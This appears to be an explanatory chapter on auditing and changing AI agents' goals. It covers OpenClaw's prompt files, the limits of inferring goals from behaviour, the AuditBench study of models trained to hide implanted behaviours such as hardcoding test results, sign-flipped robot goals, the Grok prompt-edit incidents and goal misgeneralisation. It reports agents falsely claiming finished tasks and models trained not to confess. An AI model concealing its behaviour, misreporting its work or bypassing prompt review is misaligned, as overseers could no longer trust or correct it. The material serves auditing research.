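When an agent's goal is stored in a network's weights, an auditor cannot read it directly and has to infer it from the agent's behaviour, training records and measurements inside the network. The original reward function and training data are worth reading if they still exist, but the goal the network learned from them may differ from what they specify.

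Asking an agent what its goal is takes little effort, but the answer is unreliable. *Agents of Chaos* describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents fail. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. An agent's description of its own goal comes from the same model as those reports, so it needs the same checking.

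### The text files of an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw ought to be an easy case, because its goals are in plain text and its documentation is detailed. The files sit together in one folder, the workspace:

| File | Contents | Do sub-agents receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions and priorities | Yes |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and behavioural boundaries | No |
| TOOLS.md | Notes on local tools, which do not control which tools the agent has | Yes |
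| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and self-description | No |
| USER.md | Information about the user | No |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Checklist for periodic background check-ins | No |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts, preferences and decisions | No |
| BOOTSTRAP.md | First-run script, which the agent deletes afterwards | No |

The last column, which follows OpenClaw's *System prompt*, matters to an auditor. If the rule about suppliers is only in SOUL.md and the main agent hands the payments to a sub-agent, the sub-agent never receives the rule. In the version that *Agents of Chaos* describes, the model receives MEMORY.md in private sessions but not in group chats. An owner who tells the agent in private never to mention a client's name, and sees it save the instruction to MEMORY.md, might assume that the rule applies in the group chat too.

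OpenClaw's *Configuration* gives a default limit of 20,000 characters per file and a limit of 60,000 for all the files together. Four files of 18,000 characters would each be within the first limit but together exceed the second by 12,000. An owner can set different limits for each agent, stop OpenClaw from repeating the files on some follow-up turns, or stop it from loading them at all. The defaults have also changed between versions, and an earlier copy of OpenClaw's *System prompt* gives 12,000 characters per file. The auditor therefore has to check the installed version and its settings.

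The command `/context list` makes that check quick, because it prints the size of each file on disk next to the size of the text that the model received. In the sample output in OpenClaw's *Context*, TOOLS.md has 54,210 characters on disk, of which 20,962 reached the model. Someone who audited that agent by reading the file would have read more than 33,000 characters that were not in the prompt. (The same sample gives the limit as 12,000 characters per file, which does not fit the other figures, so it is a poor guide to what any real installation does.)

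Text beyond the limit may still reach the model. When OpenClaw cuts a file, it adds a notice that some files are incomplete, without naming them, and that the model should read them directly. If the model does so, the missing text enters the context as a tool result. A rule near the end of a long file can therefore be present in one session and absent from the next. *Agents of Chaos* concludes that OpenClaw probably does not load the agent's daily logs, which it keeps as notes, and that the agent reads them because the default AGENTS.md contains an instruction to do so. If so, deleting that instruction would also remove the logs from the context.

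Even a short, complete file on disk may differ from what the model receives. OpenClaw allows hooks, small programs that run at fixed points, to alter the files' text before it reaches the model. OpenClaw's own example is swapping SOUL.md for another persona. An auditor who checked only the workspace would find the original persona. Add-ons for a particular company's models can also insert their own text into the system prompt or replace some of its standard sections.

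According to *Workspace Structure*, a description of OpenClaw's source code, the files come in a fixed order: AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md, TOOLS.md, BOOTSTRAP.md and MEMORY.md. When two files conflict, which one prevails depends on the model, not on the order alone, so it is something to test.

`/context` reports sizes, not the full text, so the surest way to complete the trace is to record the request the machine sends to the model. OpenClaw's own record can also be incomplete when it runs on top of Codex, OpenAI's agent program, because Codex finds and loads AGENTS.md itself and can add other material after OpenClaw has passed on its part. The company that runs the model may add its own text after that.

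OpenClaw's skills are instruction files for particular jobs, and the model reads one only when it needs it. The prompt lists each skill with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents do. An auditor with a log of the prompt can therefore tell which version of a skill was available in a past session. Logging a hash of SOUL.md on every turn would also let the auditor tell which version of the persona was in use, which matters for agents that can edit their own files.

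None of this shows that the model obeys what it receives. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) studied OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that such files influence the model's output but do not enforce anything, and that later text in the context can override them. OpenClaw likewise describes the safety section of its prompt as advisory and directs owners to tool permissions, approvals and sandboxing to enforce limits.

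A simple first test is to add a harmless, conspicuous instruction at the very end of a file, such as ending every reply with the word "heron". If the word appears, the end of the file is reaching the model. If it doesn't, the auditor can check the recorded request to see whether OpenClaw cut the text or the model ignored it. Passing this test is weak evidence that the agent will follow the rule on suppliers, because an urgent e-mail may argue against that rule but is unlikely to argue against the harmless instruction. The auditor still has to test the rule itself, with invoices that give the agent a reason to break it, and repeat the test in a private session, a group chat and a sub-agent.

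### Why behaviour alone does not settle the goal

Suppose that the auditor cannot look inside the agent and can only watch it. Even unlimited watching would not determine the goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that any policy at all is optimal for some utility function. Given a policy π, define

u(history) = 1 if the latest action is the one π would take, and 0 otherwise

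Utility in their model lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and an agent that follows π gets 1 every time. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the agent's total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. By this definition, even a robot that drives in circles because of a broken wheel perfectly maximises a utility function, one that rewards driving in circles.

That utility function looks contrived because it only restates the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They wrote about machines that infer what people want from what people do, but their mathematics applies to any agent that might make mistakes.

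An agent can be modeled as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer who already knows π completely can predict every action, so further watching adds nothing. The observer only has to work out which p and R produced π. One theorem about this model is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

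Three odd explanations therefore fit every agent:

- The agent has no preferences. R is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π regardless.
- The agent values exactly the actions it takes. R is 1 for those actions and 0 for all others, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent dislikes exactly the actions it takes. R is −1 for those actions and 0 for all others, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

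Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation or a policy by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward function produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three odd explanations are about as simple as possible, because they consist of the policy plus a few short operations. A sensible explanation, which separates what the agent wants from the errors it makes in pursuing it, has to contain more information, so it will probably be longer. A preference for simplicity would then favour the odd explanations.

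It also cannot separate a sensible explanation from the same explanation with its signs reversed. A grid-world agent that collects diamonds and avoids rocks might have a = 1 and b = −1 and choose its moves well, or it might have a = −1 and b = 1 and choose the worst available moves by its own standard. Both descriptions predict the same moves on every board, and changing one into the other takes only a couple of minus signs.

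Acting on a wrongly inferred goal could lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, for any policy a helper follows, there is a reward function compatible with the observations under which the helper's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the first theorem because program length depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann claim their result only for "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition.

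The ambiguity also matters less for some purposes than for others. The rival explanations all fit the same policy, so an auditor who only needs to know what this agent will do doesn't have to choose between them. But a real auditor has seen only a sample of the policy, and wants to know the goal to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. An auditor who concludes only that the agent values exactly the actions it takes can't predict its moves on a new board. The goal also matters when someone wants to keep it and replace the planner, for example by giving the same instructions to a more capable model.

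### What interventions and training records add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring an agent's goal requires assumptions that an observer cannot get from its behaviour. For people, those assumptions have to come from a source such as our shared sense of what counts as a mistake. An auditor of software can also use records of how the agent was built, if its developers kept them.

An auditor can rule out some of the odd explanations by changing the goal and watching the result. If the agent had no preferences and its planner always output the same policy, editing goal.txt would make no difference, so that explanation is wrong if the agent responds to the new value of b. This test can't rule out the mirror image, in which the goal and the planner are both reversed, because the two reversals cancel out both before and after the edit. To reject it, the auditor has to look at the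 planner, which in the file-reading program means finding the line of the search routine that picks the highest total.

A trained policy has no goal file to edit, but an auditor can still vary the agent's environment. Some of the ambiguity about the agent's goal is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding a constant to each leaves its preferences the same. Some arises because the observer has seen the agent in too few environments. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching an optimal agent under every possible set of dynamics would resolve this second kind. No auditor can do that, and trained agents are rarely optimal, so the choice of environments matters a great deal.

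Training records help with that choice. Suppose the goal area was in the top right corner of every training board. Training would then have rewarded "take diamonds to the goal area" and "take diamonds to the top right corner" equally. An auditor who knows this can move the goal area and see where the agent takes the diamonds, whereas one without the records might test a thousand boards from the same generator and never find out which goal the agent has. The records also make it implausible that the agent is trying to avoid diamonds and failing, since training rewarded successful deliveries.

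This narrows the range of possible goals but does not reduce it to one. The auditor can test only the distinctions that somebody has thought of, and real training data contains far more accidental regularities than a grid does.

### AuditBench

To find out how well auditors do, researchers need agents whose hidden tendencies they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such agents from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. Each plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 implanted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up constantly. Others appear only in particular circumstances, as when a model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions or gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

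Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of implanting it with two ways of hiding it. To implant the behaviour, they trained half the models on 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had displayed the behaviour.

At that stage, many models would describe their behaviour when asked. The researchers used an automated system to extract these confessions and had another model rewrite the answers to remove them. The softer form of anti-confession training used only the rewritten answers as examples, while the harder form also penalised the original confessions. Afterwards, all the models still displayed their behaviour more strongly than untrained Llama.

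The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could set system prompts and talk to the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to submit ten guesses about the target's behaviour. Another model compared them with the true behaviour, and one correct guess counted as success. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each target in each of 13 configurations, for a total of 896 audits per configuration.

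| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. Prefilling sets the first words of the target's answer. In the three best configurations, a separate model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the results together. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than with ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it.

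The training method mattered more than the tool. On document-trained models with the softer anti-confession training, text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 86.6% of runs, and the harder training lowered this only to 82.6%. These models had learned their behaviour from plain text, so asking them to continue plain text tends to bring it out. Tools helped far less on demonstration-trained models. When those models had the harder anti-confession training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

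Tools that look inside the network gave mixed results. On the document-trained models with softer training, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the network's activity into features that a person can label. It flagged features related to AI governance in a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, and success on that model rose from one run in 16 to eight. In another case, it flagged features for competitive programming problems in a model that cheats by hardcoding the expected test results. Despite this relevant evidence, the investigator kept asking generic coding questions and did not form the right hypothesis.

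When it wrote the user's side of a conversation, the model that favours Anthropic's researchers kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator therefore compared how the model treated people from different laboratories, and found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained version. Both versions had the softer training.

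The 58% success rate overstates how useful the investigator would be in a real audit, because the auditor would also have to work out which of its ten guesses was right. Ten different random picks from the list of 14 behaviours would have succeeded 71% of the time, so the score is meaningful only because the investigator didn't have the list and had to come up with the possibilities itself. Every target had an implanted behaviour, so the success rate also doesn't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even at the time, and a stronger one might use the same tools better.

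People have done well in at least one comparable test. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that Anthropic had earlier trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it, and three of the teams found the objective. They also cite a game in which auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that had deliberately underperformed on tests.

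Later work has improved the tools but has changed this pattern less. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a trained model with a reference model to find words that training has made too unlikely to appear in normal output. One of its methods does much better than earlier tools on AuditBench models trained on documents, but stays near the baseline on those trained on demonstrations. A second method performs as well without the original model, which outside auditors often lack.

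An auditor can fail to find a behaviour because the model barely shows it. Before trying out its method, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against the untrained Qwen3-14B, a smaller model for which Sheshadri and colleagues had also released versions of PRISM-4. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the confidence interval for its lead over the untrained model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. The method worked on all seven, but these were the models with the most pronounced behaviours. The finding does not overturn the main AuditBench results, which come from the larger Llama models.

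### Goals that nobody implanted

Researchers can calculate a tool's success rate only if they know what it should find, which they do when they have implanted the behaviour themselves. If a tool misses a behaviour that a model demonstrably has, that failure is informative wherever the behaviour came from. Success is weaker evidence that the tool would find goals that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small and easily interpreted part of the network's internal activity, while an accidental goal might be spread more widely. Their document-trained models had also read thousands of descriptions of what they were supposed to do, and an accidental goal would come with no such description.

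An accidental goal could also be easier to find than the goals in AuditBench, whose researchers trained the models not to confess. A model that picked up a bad habit from a flawed reward function might display it openly to anyone who looked in the right place. Whether it would hide the habit depends on its training and abilities, and the AuditBench results can't settle that because the researchers added the concealment deliberately.

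An auditor who has found a behaviour may also still not know the goal behind it. A model might flatter the user to get high ratings, to prolong the conversation or out of a habit that serves no further end. In each case the model would act differently once flattery stopped working, so the auditor still has to test it in situations that distinguish these explanations.

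## Changing a goal written in code or in a file

An audit may show that an agent has the wrong goal, or its owner may want a different one. If the goal is written in code or in a file that the agent follows, the owner can change it by editing the text. Most of the work comes before and after the edit, which may itself take only seconds.

| Step | Goal in code | Goal in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Find every copy | Search the source code, including old modules that can still run | Search files, databases and prompts, and list the running programs that have already loaded them |
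| Edit | Change the source and rebuild the program | Change the value or the wording |
| Review | Most organisations already require it | Somebody has to set it up |
| Test where the old and new goals disagree | Compare the old build with the new one | Run the same program with the old file and the new one |
| Release | Install a new version and restart | Wait for the next turn, session or start-up, or force a reload |
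| Watch | Compare behaviour before and after the new version | The same, but starting at once, because the change can reach every agent within minutes |
| Keep a way back | Keep the previous build | Keep the previous file, with a version number |

The first step is easy to underestimate because the same limit may be written in several places. The invoice agent's harness blocks any payment above 1,000, but the limit may also appear in AGENTS.md and in a sub-agent's definition file. If the owner raises the limit to 2,000 only in the harness, the model may still refuse to pay an invoice for 1,500 because AGENTS.md still contains the old limit. If the owner edits only AGENTS.md, the model attempts the payment and the harness blocks it. A designer can avoid both failures by storing the number once and having the harness insert it into every prompt that mentions it.

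Review also works differently for the two forms. A reviewer can work out the effect of changing −1 to 1 in the grid-world program by reading the surrounding lines. This isn't possible for a new sentence in a system prompt, so the reviewer needs to see test results alongside the edit.

As in an audit, those tests have to include cases where the two goals lead to different choices, and such cases can be rarer than they seem. Suppose the owner of the grid-world agent wants it to avoid rocks more strongly and changes b from −1 to −2. Compare two finished boards, one of which has D more diamonds and R more rocks in the goal area than the other. The old goal favours the fuller board when D − R is above zero, and the new goal favours it when D − 2R is above zero. They give opposite answers only if

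R < D < 2R

With one extra rock, D would have to be a whole number between 1 and 2, which is impossible. The smallest reversal has two extra rocks and three extra diamonds, which score +1 under the old goal and −1 under the new one. If the boards in a test suite never differ by more than one rock, the edit can create or break ties but can't reverse a preference, so the tests might pass even if the program were still using the old file.

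For the invoice agent, the informative test cases are invoices between 1,000 and 2,000. The tester should also include invoices for which both goals give the same result, such as a small one from an unlisted supplier, to check that the edit changed nothing else.

After the release, payments between 1,000 and 2,000 should start to appear in the log. If invoices for these amounts are arriving but no such payments appear, the old goal is still in force somewhere. During a staged release, some agents have the old goal while others have the new one, which can cause trouble when they share a workspace. For example, if one grid-world robot has b = 1 and its neighbour has b = −1, the first pushes rocks into the goal area and the second has a reason to push them out again.

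Restoring an earlier version of a goal is usually quicker when the goal is stored in a file than when it is written in code. Either way, this doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as payments it made under the faulty version.

### A helpful robot and one changed line

For *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016, formally published in 2018), Vanderelst and Winfield built a robot that helps a person in a simple game, then edited its explicit goal by changing one line of its program.

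The experiment used two Nao robots, humanoids 60 cm tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one wrong. A red robot played a human who set off towards one of them without knowing which was correct. A blue robot played the assistant, which had this information. Four overhead cameras tracked both robots 30 times a second.

About once a second, the assistant's program considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or staying put and pointing to either button. It then predicted where each action would leave both robots. It inferred the human's target from her direction of movement, and it assumed that she would go wherever the assistant pointed. If the two were going to come within half a metre of each other, it predicted that both would stop there, because both robots ran the same kind of obstacle avoidance. Finally it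 scored each predicted position:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 on the wrong button, 0.5 at a quarter of a metre, and 0.99 at 0.7 metres. The program calculated one q for the human and another for the assistant, and a single line determined how they counted:

- Helpful robot: score = the human's q
- Competitive robot: score = the assistant's own q
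- Aggressive robot: score = −(the human's q)

The assistant carried out the action with the highest score, provided that the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 0.2.

Suppose the human is heading for the wrong button. If the assistant does nothing, she ends up there, so d = 0 and q = 1/(1 + exp(2.5)), or about 0.08. If it points to the correct button, 2 metres away, d = 2 and q is almost exactly 1. The table gives the values for the other actions. Its distances are assumptions: the buttons are 2 metres apart, the assistant stands midway between them, and if it walks to the wrong button, it arrives first and the human stops half a metre short.

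| Assistant's action | Helpful score | Competitive score | Aggressive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.08 | 0.9994 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the correct button | 0.08 | 1.0000 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the wrong button | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| Point to the correct button | 1.00 | 0.9994 | −1.00 |
| Point to the wrong button | 0.08 | 0.9994 | −0.08 |

The helpful robot points to the correct button. The minus sign makes that action the worst instead of the best, and three others now tie for first place, so the formula doesn't determine which of them the robot takes. In the experiment, the aggressive robot did nothing when the human headed for the wrong button, and pointed to the wrong button when she headed for the correct one. The competitive robot walked to the correct button whichever one she had chosen. In this example it prefers walking to standing still by only a tiny margin, less than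 0.001, because q measures distance from the wrong button and hardly rises after the first metre.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building an ethical robot also makes it easier to build an unethical one, because both can use the same predictions. On this view, a separate, explicit goal is as easy to corrupt as to correct. They considered making a robot authenticate its rules with a secure server before it could operate, but doubted that this would deter determined designers or hackers, and looked to legislation instead. In his blog post *The Dark side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Winfield put more trust in the server, which would issue a cryptographic "ticket" that the robot needs to enable its ethical functions. He would still build ethical robots because he thinks the benefits far outweigh the risks.

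The experiment supports the conclusion better for the aggressive robot than for the competitive one. The aggressive robot had to predict that the human would follow its arm in order to mislead her, and that prediction is part of the system for helping her. The competitive robot needed little more than the location of the correct button to win the game, which a robot with no ethical rules could also use.

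The number of lines that must be changed is also a poor measure of how easy a goal is to corrupt. Someone has to get access to the line and get the change past any review, and someone with complete control of the robot could replace the whole program. A sign flip is also easy to catch, because one test with the human heading for the wrong button would expose it.

Readers of Winfield's post suggested designs that a single edit could not reverse. One reader proposed spreading the robot's ethics over several subsystems, such as a separate processor, wired directly to the motors, that halts any movement it predicts will harm a person. Corrupting the robot would then take several edits, but so would correcting a mistaken rule. The extra work is reasonable for a rule that should hardly ever change, such as not hitting people, but a serious drawback for a rule the owner expects to revise.

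Another reader, Marius Stücheli, proposed combining the evaluation of ethics with that of effectiveness, so that inverting the result would produce a robot that was bad at doing harm. Whether this works depends on how the two are combined. If the program multiplied an ethical score, negative for harmful actions, by a measure of effectiveness, then putting a minus sign in front of the product would make the robot choose the most effective harmful action. The designer would need a combination in which reversing the ethical evaluation necessarily spoiled the evaluation of effectiveness, and someone who understood the code could still look for a way to reverse only the ethical evaluation.

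### The Grok edit of 14 May 2025

xAI has had several public failures in changing the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The first came in February 2025, when an employee added an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users could read the prompt and objected. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, told them that the company had reverted the edit immediately and that the system was working as it should.

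The second edit had a larger effect. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process for prompts. Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did so when asked about a wrestling match and about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted.

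xAI restored the previous prompt and promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not explain how somebody had got past the existing review, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out.

The edit may also have affected answers on other subjects. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this could have been a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" in general. xAI had not confirmed a connection. If this was a side effect, tests limited to questions about South Africa would not have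 revealed it. In the grid-world program, by contrast, changing b affects the score only through the number of rocks.

xAI kept its promise to publish, at least for a time. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited the company with regularly releasing the prompts used across its Grok products. But the published text was not always the text in use, as a third incident had already shown that July.

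Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that around 4 July, xAI changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Late on 7 July, an update to code elsewhere in the system reactivated a set of outdated instructions. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

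To find the cause, xAI's engineers experimented with removing parts of the instructions. They blamed three lines, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The programmer Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the first line never appeared in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically on release.

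The July failure began at the first step in the table. The outdated instructions were still stored where a code update could reach them, so a rule requiring review of prompt edits would not necessarily have caught them. The failure also reflects poorly on xAI's monitoring. Two months after promising round-the-clock monitoring, xAI took 16 hours to switch the bot off, whereas the May behaviour had ended within a few hours.

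xAI appears to have stopped publishing Grok's prompts since then. In September 2026, its GitHub page showed updates to several other projects that month, but the repository of Grok prompts had last changed on 18 November 2025. xAI could have left every prompt unchanged for ten months, but that would be surprising for a product under active development. In April, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major laboratory that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. The repository does not show whether the promised checks on employees are in place.

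An authorised prompt can also be harmful. A UK lawmaker suing xAI over sexualised images of her alleges that Grok's system prompt specified "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content", according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). If the allegation is correct, a check on who may edit the prompt would not have helped unless the reviewers had also objected to its content.

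Restoring a prompt does not necessarily restore the behaviour. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained softer after xAI had removed the February instruction. In tests that April, Grok no longer named the two men as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training or some other control may explain this. The owner therefore has to repeat the tests from before the edit, as well as compare the files, to confirm that a rollback has worked.

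External reporting rules could supply some of the missing record. The EU's code of practice for AI companies, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. But such a report would not reveal an edit that lasted a few hours unless the company also had to log changes.

### Subgoals that outlive their parent

Even when an agent accepts an edit to its goal, it may already have derived subgoals from the old one, started plans and assigned tasks. The owner never wrote these down, so a search of the files will not find them.

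*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposes a design for future AI systems in which the values of subgoals would update automatically. A subgoal has no value of its own. It takes its value from a parent goal, and only for as long as the agent expects it to lead to that goal. In one example, an agent rates doing A at 23.75 and not doing A at 8.94, so A is worth the difference, 14.81. An event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, so E is worth 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. Then B, which gives A part of its value, becomes less desirable, and the rating of doing A falls to 19. The difference shrinks to 10.06, and the value of E falls to 0.83 × 10.06 = 8.35 without anyone editing it. If the rating of doing A fell to 8.94, E would be worth nothing and the agent would have no reason to pursue it.

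Yudkowsky calls subgoals "cached" states. An agent with enough computing power could judge every action directly by its top-level goals, but real agents store subgoals to save computation. A stored subgoal can become stale, so that the agent keeps pursuing it after the reason for it has gone. He also warns programmers against promoting a subgoal to a top-level goal. If they want an AI to improve itself so that it can help people more, they should record that reason in the goal system. If self-improvement were a separate top-level goal, the AI would value it even if it stopped helping anyone.

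BDI agents, by contrast, are designed to keep their goals for some time. An agent's commitment strategy is its rule for when to drop a goal. In GOAL, an agent by default keeps a goal until it believes the goal has been achieved, which de Boer and colleagues call blind commitment. BDI theory also describes single-minded commitment, where the agent drops a goal if it believes the goal is impossible, and open-minded commitment, where it keeps an intention only while it still has the goal that the intention serves.

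A robot is fetching a ladder to change a lamp when its owner decides to keep the old lamp. A blindly committed robot fetches the ladder anyway, and a single-minded robot does too, because fetching the ladder is still possible. An open-minded robot stops, but only if it checks whether changing the lamp is still a goal. In GOAL, a programmer can override blind commitment with the `drop` action, but has to know exactly what that action removes.

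The shopping agent shows how a subgoal can survive. Its goal that both the Dennett and the Bratman be bought gave it a separate goal for each book. Now the user cancels the order, and the programmer uses the obvious command:

drop(Dennett bought **and** Bratman bought)

De Boer and colleagues define `drop` so that it removes every goal that logically entails the one in brackets. The joint goal entails itself, so it disappears. But "the Dennett is bought" does not entail that both books are, so that goal stays, and so does the one for the Bratman. The agent therefore goes on to buy both. The command that works looks stranger:

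drop(Dennett bought **or** Bratman bought)

All three goals entail that at least one of the books is bought, so this removes all three. The command `drop(true)` would also remove them, but it would remove every other goal in the goal base too.

If the user cancels only the Dennett, `drop(Dennett bought)` removes the joint goal and the goal for that book, and correctly keeps the goal for the Bratman. But if the agent has already put the Dennett in the shopping cart, the book stays there even though the goal base is now correct, because dropping a goal changes nothing outside the agent and the program has no action for taking a book out. The agent then finds the Bratman, adds it and pays for everything in the cart, so the user receives both books.

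A designer can deal with stale subgoals by storing each one with its parent goal and the parent's version number. When the parent changes, the program discards or recalculates everything that carries the old number. Half-finished work needs its own clean-up action, such as removing a book from the cart.

Language-model agents make this harder because their plans are often just text. An edit to AGENTS.md may reach the model on the next turn, but the conversation can still contain a plan that the model wrote under the old rule. A sub-agent may never receive the correction. Suppose the owner of the invoice agent removes a supplier from the approved list at noon, five minutes after the main agent gave a sub-agent twelve payments to make, two of them to that supplier. The sub-agent's instructions were correct when it received them, and it will probably make all twelve payments. The owner could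 stop it and start again, but only if someone remembers that it is running. It would be more reliable for the harness to check each payment against the current list immediately before sending the money, which would block those two payments and allow the other ten.

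## Changing a goal that was learned in training

When a goal is in a network's weights, there is no text to edit. The trained grid-world agent no longer uses the score function it was trained with, so changing b from −1 to 1 in that function has no effect until someone retrains the network on boards that contain rocks.

Changing the weights by hand isn't practical either. Each training step alters nearly every weight slightly, in whichever direction makes high-scoring moves more likely. After thousands of steps, the effect of b = −1 lies scattered across numbers that also help the network recognise walls and find routes. Nobody can tell which of them to change, or what else would change with them. Developers therefore use less direct methods:

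| Method | What it alters | Main cost | How long it lasts | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting over the learned goal | The text the model receives | Writing the prompt | While the text is in the context and the model follows it | Run the same cases with and without the prompt, and with text that argues against it |
| Further training on examples | The weights | Collecting examples and a training run | Until later training changes it | Test on unrelated subjects as well as the trained one |
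| Training on a written specification | The weights | Generating documents from the specification, then several stages of training | Until later training changes it | Test behaviour in situations that the training material never showed |
| Changing internal activity | The network's activity while it runs | Sample answers and access to the network's internals | While the program keeps applying the change | Test at several strengths, and check that the answers still make sense |

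### When the right reward produces the wrong goal

Retraining an agent with a corrected reward function does not guarantee that it will learn the corrected goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts at the left end of the level, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

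The reward function was correct, but the training levels gave the agent no reason to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in new circumstances but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to pursue them anywhere. An agent in a maze game needed more variation. It had learned to go to the upper right corner, where the cheese always was, and it kept relying on location until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large region.

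Langosco and colleagues also looked for the learned goal inside the CoinRun agent. Their training method produces an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which rates each situation by forecasting the points still to come. The critic gave its highest ratings to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, so correcting the critic's ratings would not have corrected the agent's behavior.

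The examples used to retrain an agent therefore have to include cases where the old and new goals lead to different choices, just as the tests of an edited goal file do. They also have to distinguish the new goal from any simpler one that would earn the same reward. This is harder because somebody has to think of the simpler goal first.

### Prompting over the learned goal

Suppose training has made the invoice agent refuse to pay any supplier who is not on the approved list, and its owner now wants it to pay such suppliers up to 100. The easiest method is to write that permission into AGENTS.md. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the agent still tends to refuse, and the new instruction has to outweigh that tendency each time one of these suppliers sends an invoice.

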